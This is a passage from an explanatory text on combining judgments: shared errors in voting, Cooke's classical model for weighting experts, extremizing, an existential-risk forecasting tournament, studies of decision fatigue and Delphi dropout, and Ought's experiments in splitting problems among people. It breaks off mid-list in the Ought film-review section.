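Shared errors limit what voting can achieve at each step. Suppose each judge still has a 1% error rate, but half of those errors come from steps that mislead everybody, such as ones with an ambiguous instruction. Three judges per step then get all 100 steps right about 60% of the time, compared with 97% if their errors were independent. No number of judges could raise that above 61%, so rewriting the ambiguous instruction would help more than adding a fourth judge.

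This kind of redundancy cannot catch a missing branch, because every judge answers the same list of questions. Having several people draw the tree separately and then merging their trees helps more. A cause is then lost only if everyone overlooks it, as with a fact that several jurors heard. People with the same training tend to overlook the same causes, so the tree-builders should have different backgrounds.

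Redundancy doesn't resolve the doctrinal paradox either, because a hundred copies of each of the three judges would produce the same majorities and the same contradiction.

### When splitting improves an estimate

Splitting a question can still help by drawing on knowledge that a direct guess would leave unused. Most people have no idea how many trips passengers would make on a new transit line in a year, but they may have a reasonable idea of how many people live near it, what share of them would use it, and how often.

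Suppose a quantity is the product of three components, and that direct guesses of it are typically wrong by a factor of 10, while estimates of each component are typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the three errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3. If all three err in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 8, which is still slightly better than guessing directly. But if each component estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 5, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 16 even when the errors are independent, which is worse than guessing directly.

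Forecasting research fits this arithmetic. MacGregor and Armstrong reported in 1994 that estimating the components of a quantity and multiplying them improved accuracy for extreme, highly uncertain quantities, but often made estimates of more familiar quantities worse. People already had a usable sense of those familiar totals, and splitting them up mainly added more chances for error.

An estimate also differs from a proof in that its errors can cancel. Too high a figure for the local population can offset too low a figure for the number of trips, but a second mistake cannot be relied on to correct a false step in an argument. Careful estimates of the three components will not help if the formula leaves out passengers who arrive by connecting bus. A planner can guard against that by also collecting direct estimates from people who have not seen the components. If the two results differ by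 a factor of 50, the planner has reason to look for a missing component before trusting either.

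## Expert panels on rare risks: overconfidence, weighting and lasting disagreement

Even after a quantity is split into components, someone has to estimate each one, and for rare events there may be few records to consult. A city that wants to know how likely its new tunnel is to flood in the next fifty years has to ask engineers and hydrologists. How sure they are matters as much as their best guess, since a planner would respond differently to "between 1% and 2%" and "between 0.01% and 20%". Some organisers of expert elicitations therefore test how reliable each specialist's stated confidence is before they use it.

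### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 1988, which they called the classical model. Scientists relied on it during the long eruption of the volcano on Montserrat, in the Caribbean, and have used it for questions in public health and aviation safety. As Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain, the analyst scores experts on how well they judge their own uncertainty and turns the scores into weights. For a volcano panel, an elicitation would go roughly like this:

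1. The analyst writes the questions that matter, such as how far the next large flow of hot ash will travel. The analyst also writes perhaps ten seed questions from the same field, with answers that the analyst knows and the experts do not.
2. For every question, each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The outer two numbers form a 90% interval, which should contain the truth nine times out of ten.
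3. The analyst compares the seed answers with the true values and gives each expert a calibration score and an information score.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff.
5. On the questions that matter, the panel's answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

An expert's three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If sᵢ is the share of N true values that fell in range i, and pᵢ is the share that should have, the analyst calculates

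**D = 2N × the sum of sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) over the four ranges**

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a D at least this large through bad luck. Aspinall (2013), in *expert elicitation procedure*, describes it as a test of the hypothesis that the expert is well calibrated. The information score is higher for experts who concentrate their probability in a narrow range. Here are three imaginary volcanologists who each answered ten seed questions:

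| Expert | True values in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 89% |
| B | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 0.064 | 1.5 | 0.096 | 10% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

Expert C's ranges are the narrowest and so seem the most useful, but only four of the ten contain the true value. These experts' calibration scores differ by a factor of several hundred and their information scores by a factor of only 2.5, so C's precision can't make up for poor calibration. A calibration cutoff of 0.05 would give C no weight.

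People like C are common on real panels. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, looked at 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. If all of them had been well calibrated, about 95% would have passed a test at the usual 5% level.

The pass rate cannot be converted directly into a hit rate for 90% intervals. With ten seed questions, an expert whose intervals contain five or fewer true values always fails, but B, whose intervals contain six, narrowly passes. An expert whose intervals contain all ten can also fail if every true value falls below their median estimate, because their guesses are systematically too high.

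### Should better experts count for more?

The obvious alternative is to weight all experts equally. Clemen (1989) reviewed research on pooled forecasts in *Combining forecasts* and found that simple methods often do reasonably well compared with complex ones. Elliott (2011) gives one reason in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*. When forecasters share a large error, the best weights may be far from equal, but they improve little on equal weighting.

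If two experts make independent errors with variances of 1 and 4, the error of their plain average has a variance of 1.25, compared with 0.8 under the best weights. If they also share an error with a variance of 20, these figures become 21.25 and 20.8, a difference of about 2%. Specialists who learned from the same few disasters may well share a large error like this when they judge a rare risk.

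Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, raised two further questions. The first was whether the weights encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly. The calibration score depends on an expert's answers as a set, so someone could reach a 90% hit rate by giving nine intervals too wide to miss and one that is sure to miss. The second, which Cooke (2008) called the most important issue Clemen had raised, was whether the weights still help on questions that the analyst did not use to set them. Testing the weights on the same seed questions used to set them biases the result in their favour, because the experts who did best on those questions already have the most weight.

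Researchers have therefore tried setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses several such attempts, including Clemen's method of removing one seed question at a time. This method puts performance weights at a disadvantage, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's score on the remaining ones. The expert then gets more weight when the panel is tested on the removed question.

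*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) applied a broader test to the same 33 studies. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one study when tested on the same seed questions used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke then set the weights using every possible 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%. Performance weighting still won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good.

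This is fairly strong evidence that performance weights help on questions that resemble the seed questions. But seed questions are about things somebody has measured. Experts' skill at judging the height of past ash clouds may not predict their skill at judging a collapse that happens once in ten thousand years, and we rarely get the answers needed to test this.

Much of the benefit also comes from asking experts for their uncertainty. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared several ways to get a single prediction from a panel, using the plain average of the experts' medians as the baseline. Combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved predictions by 29%. Performance weights raised the improvement to 43%. An organiser without seed questions can therefore still get about two-thirds of the gain.

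Cooke and colleagues warn against averaging experts' percentiles instead of their distributions. If one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 10 and another's from 90 to 100, averaging the endpoints gives 45 to 55. Both experts think that range is very unlikely to contain the answer, and its precision comes only from the averaging. Averaging the distributions would keep both possibilities and show that the panel disagrees.

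Selection may matter more in a large panel of uneven quality. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasting programs with ten professional human forecasters. A team of the top ten programs trailed the professionals by only 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 programs trailed by 12.08. If the ten were chosen for their scores on the same questions, some of their advantage over the full group comes from hindsight, but the difference is very large.

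### Talking without having to agree

The classical model does not require experts to talk, which helps keep their errors separate, but a fact that only one of them knows may go unshared. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") includes discussion but does not require consensus. Experts first research the question and give a private estimate. They then see everyone's anonymous answers and discuss why they differ, with a facilitator who keeps them on track. Afterwards, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the organiser averages the second estimates.

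As in a Delphi study, the organiser has independent first estimates on file and dissenters can keep their answers. The discussion can also reveal that people have read the question differently. In trials by the protocol's developers, second estimates have generally been somewhat better than first ones. As with Delphi, some of that gain may come only from estimates moving toward the middle, and herding is still possible.

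### When averaging is too cautious

Averaging can go wrong even if every expert is perfectly calibrated. Suppose four engineers start out thinking that a tunnel is as likely to flood as not. Each then studies some evidence and arrives at 70%, which means that the evidence multiplied the odds by 7/3. If their evidence amounts to m independent pieces of this strength, the pooled odds should be

**(7/3)ᵐ to 1**

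If all four read the same report, m is 1 and the pooled answer is 70%. If they have two independent pieces of evidence between them, m is 2 and the answer is about 84%. If each studied different, independent evidence, m is 4 and the answer is about 97%. The average is 70% in every case, because it doesn't depend on where the opinions came from.

Forecasters sometimes correct for this by extremizing, or pushing the average further from 50%. A common method raises the odds to some power a greater than 1, so 70% becomes 84% when a is 2. The right value of a depends on how much evidence the experts share, which an organiser can't tell from their answers alone. The organiser can estimate a from earlier questions, but the experts may share more or less evidence on the next one. People assessing AI safety face the same uncertainty when several tests might share a flaw. Extremizing also makes the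 forecast worse if the average is on the wrong side of 50%.

Extremizing can push estimates of rare risks the wrong way because it treats 50% as the starting point. Suppose that four experts each put the chance of a disaster at 1%. Extremizing with a = 4 turns this into about one in 96 million. But if they all began with a background rate of one in a thousand, and each found independent evidence that made the disaster about ten times as likely, combining that evidence gives a probability of about 91%. An organiser who pools small probabilities therefore needs to ask first what each expert believed before seeing the evidence.

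### The persuasion tournament

All these methods assume that people will change their minds when they see good evidence. Delphi panellists changed theirs too readily, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe a tournament where people hardly changed theirs. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks estimated the chances of global disasters. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records on short-range questions, such as who will win a foreign election.

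Ezra Karger explained the set-up in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast in private, then revised their answers in teams made up of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers next put experts and superforecasters on the same teams, and in a fourth stage each team read what other teams had written. Participants had to explain their forecasts, and those whose teammates found them most useful won cash prizes. They wrote more than five million words in total.

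These were the median forecasts for 2100. In the rows for AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that field:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die within five years, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| The same, because of AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction because of AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction because of nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
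| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The agreement in the last row suggests that experts do not give higher numbers for every risk. Geological and astronomical records give a rough base rate for asteroid impacts, but nothing comparable exists for AI.

The median forecast for extinction from AI fell from 0.5% at the start to 0.38% at the end among superforecasters, and from 6% to 3% among AI experts. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger put little weight even on this change, because reassuring news about AI safety may have moved the experts, and people who talk to each other are not independent data points. He and his colleagues concluded in the published paper that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

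They thought this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by the rules of probability. It made more sense to them if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would soon show they were wrong. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

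The format may partly explain why the disagreement lasted. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers' own summary, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the question by then. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such a complicated subject. The groups also differed from the start. According to figures quoted in the same discussion, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

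More time and better discussion did little to narrow the disagreement. In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring their estimates closer. They expected the best of these questions to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

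Part of the dispute was about timing, so asking only about 2100 made the two groups' views look further apart than they were. The concerned group put the chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Both groups also thought it likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100.

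### Small probabilities and the problem of scoring

The organisers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. Hadshar reports that people who predicted others' answers well tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the best fifth at this (only five people) had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the whole group.

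Superforecasters' higher scores do not necessarily mean they are better judges of risk. They earned those scores by predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and were no better than experts at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community and have long discussed forecasts with each other, so their scores may reflect familiarity with one another's opinions.

These numbers may be less reliable than they look. The organisers also asked several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was 2%. When the organisers showed the same people a list of unlikely events with their true odds and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. When they removed the lowest odds from the list, several people chose the lowest that remained. These people seem to have meant "very unlikely" and picked a number to express it, like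 jurors who agree that an offence is serious but have no scale for putting that in dollars. Nobody had yet tried this on the experts or superforecasters, whose answers may change less because they are more used to thinking about such numbers.

### Scoring the forecasts

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

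Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
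| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts came closer than the superforecasters each time, but the four results are not independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who expected rapid progress would have done better on the whole set. The experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, where optimism made their forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

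Accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with any of the long-run risk forecasts, so it did not show whose view of extinction to trust. Cooke's model, which would weight people by their short-run record, would therefore have done little to settle the argument.

Other evaluations of AI forecasts mostly show the same pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin and still did so in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year were mostly close to the actual results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems,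 the median forecast was 40% and the best AI score was 40.7%.

Forecasters soon fell behind again. Todd (2026) notes in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September 2026. He had forecast 32% for the end of that year, which was higher than most forecasts. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers predicted when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026. With so many respondents, the random error in that median must have been small, so nearly all of the 28-year miss came from errors the researchers shared.

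The two groups may converge more through events than through argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers the same people gave nine months apart about AI's impact by 2040. They used a ten-point scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved. In the same survey, both groups' medians implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, a new model reached three hours and six minutes.

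## Fatigue: parole rulings, medical decisions and panel dropout

Researchers use the word "fatigue" for several different things that can happen when someone makes many judgments in a row. The person may become less accurate, may put in less effort and fall back on an easy answer, so that errors lean one way, or may quit, which leaves the group's answer to those who remain. The best-known study is about falling back on easy answers, although people often cite it as evidence that tired judges make worse decisions.

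### The Israeli parole rulings

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) studied 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges on two Israeli parole boards. Most prisoners requested parole, and the rest requested a change in the terms of their parole or imprisonment. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two food breaks that split the day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end.

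Refusals took less work than favourable rulings. They took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written verdicts averaged 47 words rather than 90. Refusing also left the prisoner's situation as it was, and nearly half of the rulings counted as refusals only postponed the decision. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges who had made many decisions fell back on the status quo. They didn't measure fatigue directly, and they couldn't tell whether rest or food explained the effect of the meal breaks.

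Nobody knows which prisoners deserved release, so the study did not measure accuracy. But if the cases came in an arbitrary order, similar prisoners got different rulings, and some of those rulings must have been wrong. The argument therefore depends on the order being arbitrary. Danziger and colleagues reported that it followed the arrival of the prisoners' lawyers, and that judges chose their breaks without knowing anything about the next case. In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), Jeffrey Rachlinski, a Cornell researcher who studies judges, suspected that the judges had ordered the cases without the researchers realising it, and he wanted to see the same result in another group of judges.

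### How a judge who never tires could produce the curve

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Judges might also try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that approvals still fell after they controlled for whether prisoners had a lawyer, but did not report whether the fall was as steep.

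Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, offered a less obvious explanation. Suppose a judge plans to stop after an hour and won't start a case that looks too long to finish. Favourable rulings take longer, so with five minutes left, only 12% of the cases that would end favourably still fit, compared with 46% of the others. If 36% of all cases merit a favourable ruling, their share among the cases that fit is

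**(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 13%**

The judge leaves the longer case until the next session, which raises the approval rate at the start of that session. To do this, the judge needs only a rough idea of how long the next case will take, perhaps from the amount of paperwork.

Glöckner simulated 10,000 cases in random order, and the approval rate fell from about 45% to near zero within a session. The fall disappeared when the simulated judge could not guess the length of the next case. But a fall of about 15 percentage points came back when Glöckner made each ruling slightly resemble the one before and, as in the original analysis, left out the last 5% of cases in each session. The omitted cases are more often favourable because long cases are more often favourable and are also more likely to run past the time limit and so end the session.

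Glöckner acknowledged that this explanation has gaps. It doesn't easily explain the high approval rate at the start of the day, because judges are unlikely to postpone a case to another day. Glöckner also thought the original effect suspiciously large, since a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to almost two standard deviations. Danziger and colleagues had proposed mental depletion as the mechanism, but when 23 laboratories tested it on 2,142 people, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations.

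### New rulings from the same boards

Two members of the original team later helped collect more data from the same setting. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 parole rulings and found that approvals fell from 60% to around 30% within a session. After adjusting for recorded differences between cases, they found that each further place in the queue lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

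Lawyers explain little of this. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely than later ones to have a lawyer, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole, which together would produce a gap of only about 3 points. Glöckner's explanation, that judges held long cases over to the next session, also did poorly, because sessions did not start with longer cases. The effect shrank but remained when Meier and colleagues left out the first three or the last three cases of each session.

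The smaller fall may partly reflect different counting. Meier and colleagues kept the last cases of each session but left out postponements, which the original study had counted as refusals and which became more common as a session went on. They also describe the order of cases differently from the original study. According to officials, the prison service set the order at random, though late vans and lawyers could change it. A moderate fall in approvals on these boards now seems fairly well supported, but its cause remains uncertain. The fall does not appear everywhere, as Plonsky and colleagues found that asylum judges, who decided at most five cases a day, were less likely to grant asylum to earlier applicants.

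### Swedish nurses at the end of a shift

A better test would give tired and rested people the same cases. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) came close, using 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line. A journal accepted the researchers' plan before they had access to the data, so they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. The 174 nurses rated on a five-point scale how urgently each caller needed to see someone in person. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often give their own usual rating for the caller's type of problem, and would give higher ratings to be safe.

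In the afternoon, two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for about half an hour and taken four. Both groups received calls from the same pool in an essentially random order. Andersson and colleagues also compared busy runs of calls just before and just after a break. The table gives the differences between the more tired and the more rested nurses, with 95% intervals in brackets:

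| Comparison | Odds of giving the usual rating | Urgency, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| End of one shift and start of another | 7% higher (6% lower to 20% higher) | 0.05 higher (0.00 to 0.10 higher) |
| Before and after a break | 9% lower (23% lower to 6% higher) | 0.04 lower (0.10 lower to 0.02 higher) |

In the researchers' Bayesian test, the data were more than 22 times as likely under "no effect" as under the predicted effect in all four cases. This probably overstates the evidence for "no effect", because the test compared it with a very wide range of possible effects, including ten-point changes on a five-point scale. Such a comparison tends to favor "no effect" even when there is a small real effect. With a range suited to small effects, the evidence on urgency at the end of a shift would be about even. The main tests also used only a small part of the data, with 9,648 calls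 in the larger comparison.

The intervals are more informative, and they largely rule out an increase in urgency of more than a tenth of a standard deviation. For comparison, Persson and colleagues had reported that an orthopaedic clinic scheduled surgery for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and 20% of the last. Andersson and colleagues designed their study to detect an effect half that size.

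In their data, nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. People who call at midnight may be sicker, and other clinics are closed then. Many earlier studies used time of day as a measure of fatigue and would have counted this difference as an effect of fatigue, which could be misleading.

The study did not check whether the ratings were right, so the nurses could have become less accurate without leaning toward higher or usual ratings. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a study that did measure accuracy, which found that financial analysts' earnings forecasts, 605,835 in all, were less accurate when the analysts had already issued many that day. However, analysts may leave the companies they know least until last, which could also explain the drop. A large, general decline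 over a working day now looks unlikely, but people may still shift modestly toward an answer that clearly takes less work.

### Easy answers in long questionnaires

Survey researchers call this kind of shortcut satisficing, which means thinking just enough to give an acceptable answer. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, list forms it could take on a Delphi panel. Members might choose the middle of the scale or the first option, skip questions, or read only the first few arguments in the feedback. They might also agree with the majority so that the study ends. The organisers would then mistake a wish to finish for consensus.

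Organisers can't easily tell these shortcuts from honest answers. In one experiment, Barrios and colleagues found that panel members were more likely to move toward the group when the feedback showed more than 75% agreement. Some may have wanted to finish, and others may have thought that so many colleagues were probably right. Markmann and colleagues found that longer and more abstract statements drew more moderate answers, which could reflect less effort or real uncertainty.

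The order of questions also affects answers, and several researchers recommend randomising it. Randomising stops the same questions from always coming last, when people are most tired, though it doesn't prevent fatigue.

### Who leaves a Delphi panel

Panel members who don't want to continue can also stop replying. Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019), in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*, examined 31 Delphi studies that chose which outcomes medical trials should measure. The share of invited people who completed the second round of voting ranged from 45% to 100%, and was about 80% or more in 25 of the studies. The 80% loss that OBrien cites from an earlier study is therefore far from typical.

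On average, the response rate was 1.4 percentage points lower for every ten extra questionnaire items and about 4 points lower for every 50 extra panel members. But 86% of the panel completed the longest questionnaire, which had 148 items. Published response rates may be higher than the true rates, since many studies don't report theirs. Only 39% of the 80 studies in *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators* reported response rates for every round.

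Dropout can create consensus even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 70 of 100 panel members support a proposal and the organisers require 75% agreement. If 7 supporters and 12 opponents leave, 63 of the remaining 81 members support it, or 78%. The proposal then passes, and the 81% response rate looks normal.

It is harder to establish whether opponents are more likely to leave. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* raises the possibility but doesn't measure it. The clearest sign comes from *Development and Validation of the Midwifery Interventions Classification*, where the 12 midwives who left after the first round had rated the quality of care lower on average than those who stayed (2.25 compared with 2.79). The panel then reached consensus on 87% of the items, more than in the first round. But its members had seen feedback by then, so the departures may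 have contributed little to the rise.

Other panels showed no clear difference between the people who left and those who stayed. In *Consensus on Culturally Competent Mental Health Services Recommendations*, the 10 people who left a panel of 66 resembled the rest in age, gender, ethnicity and role. *Delphi consensus of specialist radiologists on imaging criteria for gadolinium contrast use* reports broadly similar backgrounds among the 7 of 21 radiologists who left, though all 7 were consultants, compared with 71% of those who stayed. So few people left these panels that only a very large difference would be noticeable. People with the same job and age can also disagree about the question, so these comparisons are weak evidence of whether the dissenters left.

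People who leave panels usually give ordinary reasons. In *Beyond the canvas*, a study of how to recognise artistic talent, nine of 120 panel members left after the first round. Five cited lack of time, three cited personal reasons and one cited lack of interest. But people may also find it harder to make time if they expect to be outvoted.

Organisers could settle much of this by comparing the first-round answers of people who left and people who stayed. They could also report the share of the original panel known to agree, which is A × R if a share R of the panel finishes and a share A of the finishers agree. With 90% agreement and an 80% response rate, that share is 72%. True support may be higher, since some of the people who left probably agreed too.

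### People who label data or check AI outputs

Much like the Swedish nurses, people who label data for AI training or check samples of a system's work sort unrelated cases into categories, one after another. If the comparison holds, their answers should change little during a shift. Dropout may also matter less than on a Delphi panel, because a company can replace a labeller who quits. But the labels could still become skewed if the people who leave share a particular view of, say, offensive material.

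Easy answers are probably the greater danger, especially in audits, where "no problem" is usually correct and takes the least work. Suppose 2% of samples contain a flaw, and an attentive auditor catches 90% of the flaws and raises no false alarms. If the auditor passes a randomly chosen fifth of the samples without checking them, the share of flaws caught falls to 72%. Overall accuracy falls only from 99.8% to 99.4%, so a supervisor tracking accuracy would hardly notice. Planting samples with known flaws at random points in the session would reveal the problem.

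The order of the samples matters too. Suppose three auditors each check every sample but stop paying attention for the last fifth of the list. If they all use the same order, nobody properly checks the last fifth. If each auditor gets a separate random order, the chance that all three neglect a given sample is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

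## Ought's experiments with people who each see one small piece

In a question tree, each person's work feeds into someone else's, so one confused answer can spread, whereas an auditor who skips a sample usually spoils only that sample. Ought, the non-profit that set out rules for such trees in 2018, ran experiments from that year until early 2020 to test how well people work when each sees only a small piece of a problem.

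### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, volunteers for Ought wrote programs in relay. The first player got a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually take a short program to solve. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. After ten minutes, a second player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and code. The chain continued until someone found the answer, which the website could confirm.

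The relays solved 4 of the 40 puzzles they started. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans (2020) reported that 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, and estimated that one of these players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a puzzle alone. According to Ought's first report on the project, the relays took 281 turns, an average of seven turns, or 70 minutes, per puzzle. They therefore spent about as long on the average puzzle as one player might have needed to solve it.

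The comparison is rough and in some ways biased against the relays. Fifteen puzzles got fewer than five turns while one got 41, and some volunteers could not have solved the puzzles alone either. Goldhaber and Evans ran no controlled comparison. They thought relay was probably less efficient than one person working alone, at least with inexperienced players, but would not call it much less efficient because players might improve with practice.

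Players lost a lot of time catching up. One of them recalled, in a comment on the write-up, that some puzzles came with ten pages of notes and no clear next step. In a few cases, reading everything took the whole ten-minute turn. Turns went best when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, because the next player could do it without understanding the rest.

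A relay can stop making progress if the notes keep growing. Suppose each player has ten minutes, reading the puzzle takes three, and every turn adds half a minute of notes for later players to read. The first player has seven minutes left for work, the second has six and a half, and the fifteenth has none. The chain can then do only 52.5 minutes of useful work, however many players join. If each turn added only 15 seconds of reading, the total would be about 100 minutes. A turn spent tidying the notes can therefore help more than a turn spent on the puzzle, and some players did spend their turns tidying.

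Short turns also made mistakes hard to find. The players in the 41-turn chain were looking for numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program recorded the digits each number had used, but one faulty line didn't record the first digit. The bug was still there when the last player finished, because ten minutes was too short to understand the whole program and find it. The website could show that an answer was wrong, but not where the error was.

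### Splitting exam questions

In a relay, every player sees the whole puzzle and everything the earlier players left. Ought built a separate web app, Mosaic, for question trees, where people see only their own piece. In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people used it in seven one-hour sessions. They worked mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece.

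A question that took one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split among a group, about twelve times as long. The groups finished only a few questions. Ought was confident that groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, and thought factored cognition looked neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write instead.

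A twelvefold increase in work may be acceptable if copies of a model do it. With human volunteers, it meant that few trees reached an answer, and an unfinished tree gives little evidence about whether the method works.

### From finding answers to judging them

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking people to solve problems in pieces to asking them to judge finished answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. And if an AI system already produces good answers in its own way, people only need to split up the checking.

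In the new experiments, a judge chose between two answers to a question about a music review, such as what the reviewer thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one tried to trick the judge into picking the wrong answer, though neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six follow-up questions, and a different judge settled each one by the same process.

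The trees of subquestions still grew too large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and didn't reach an answer. Ought then introduced a version where the two experts agreed on a single path through the tree, much as in debate. Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their strategies suited only music reviews and the rules of that game. Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

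### Film reviews, one step at a time

For its next study, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), Ought dropped the back-and-forth between judges and experts. Experts wrote complete arguments in advance, and judges rated the steps.

1. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert thought at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false.
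2. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes from the review.
3. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.
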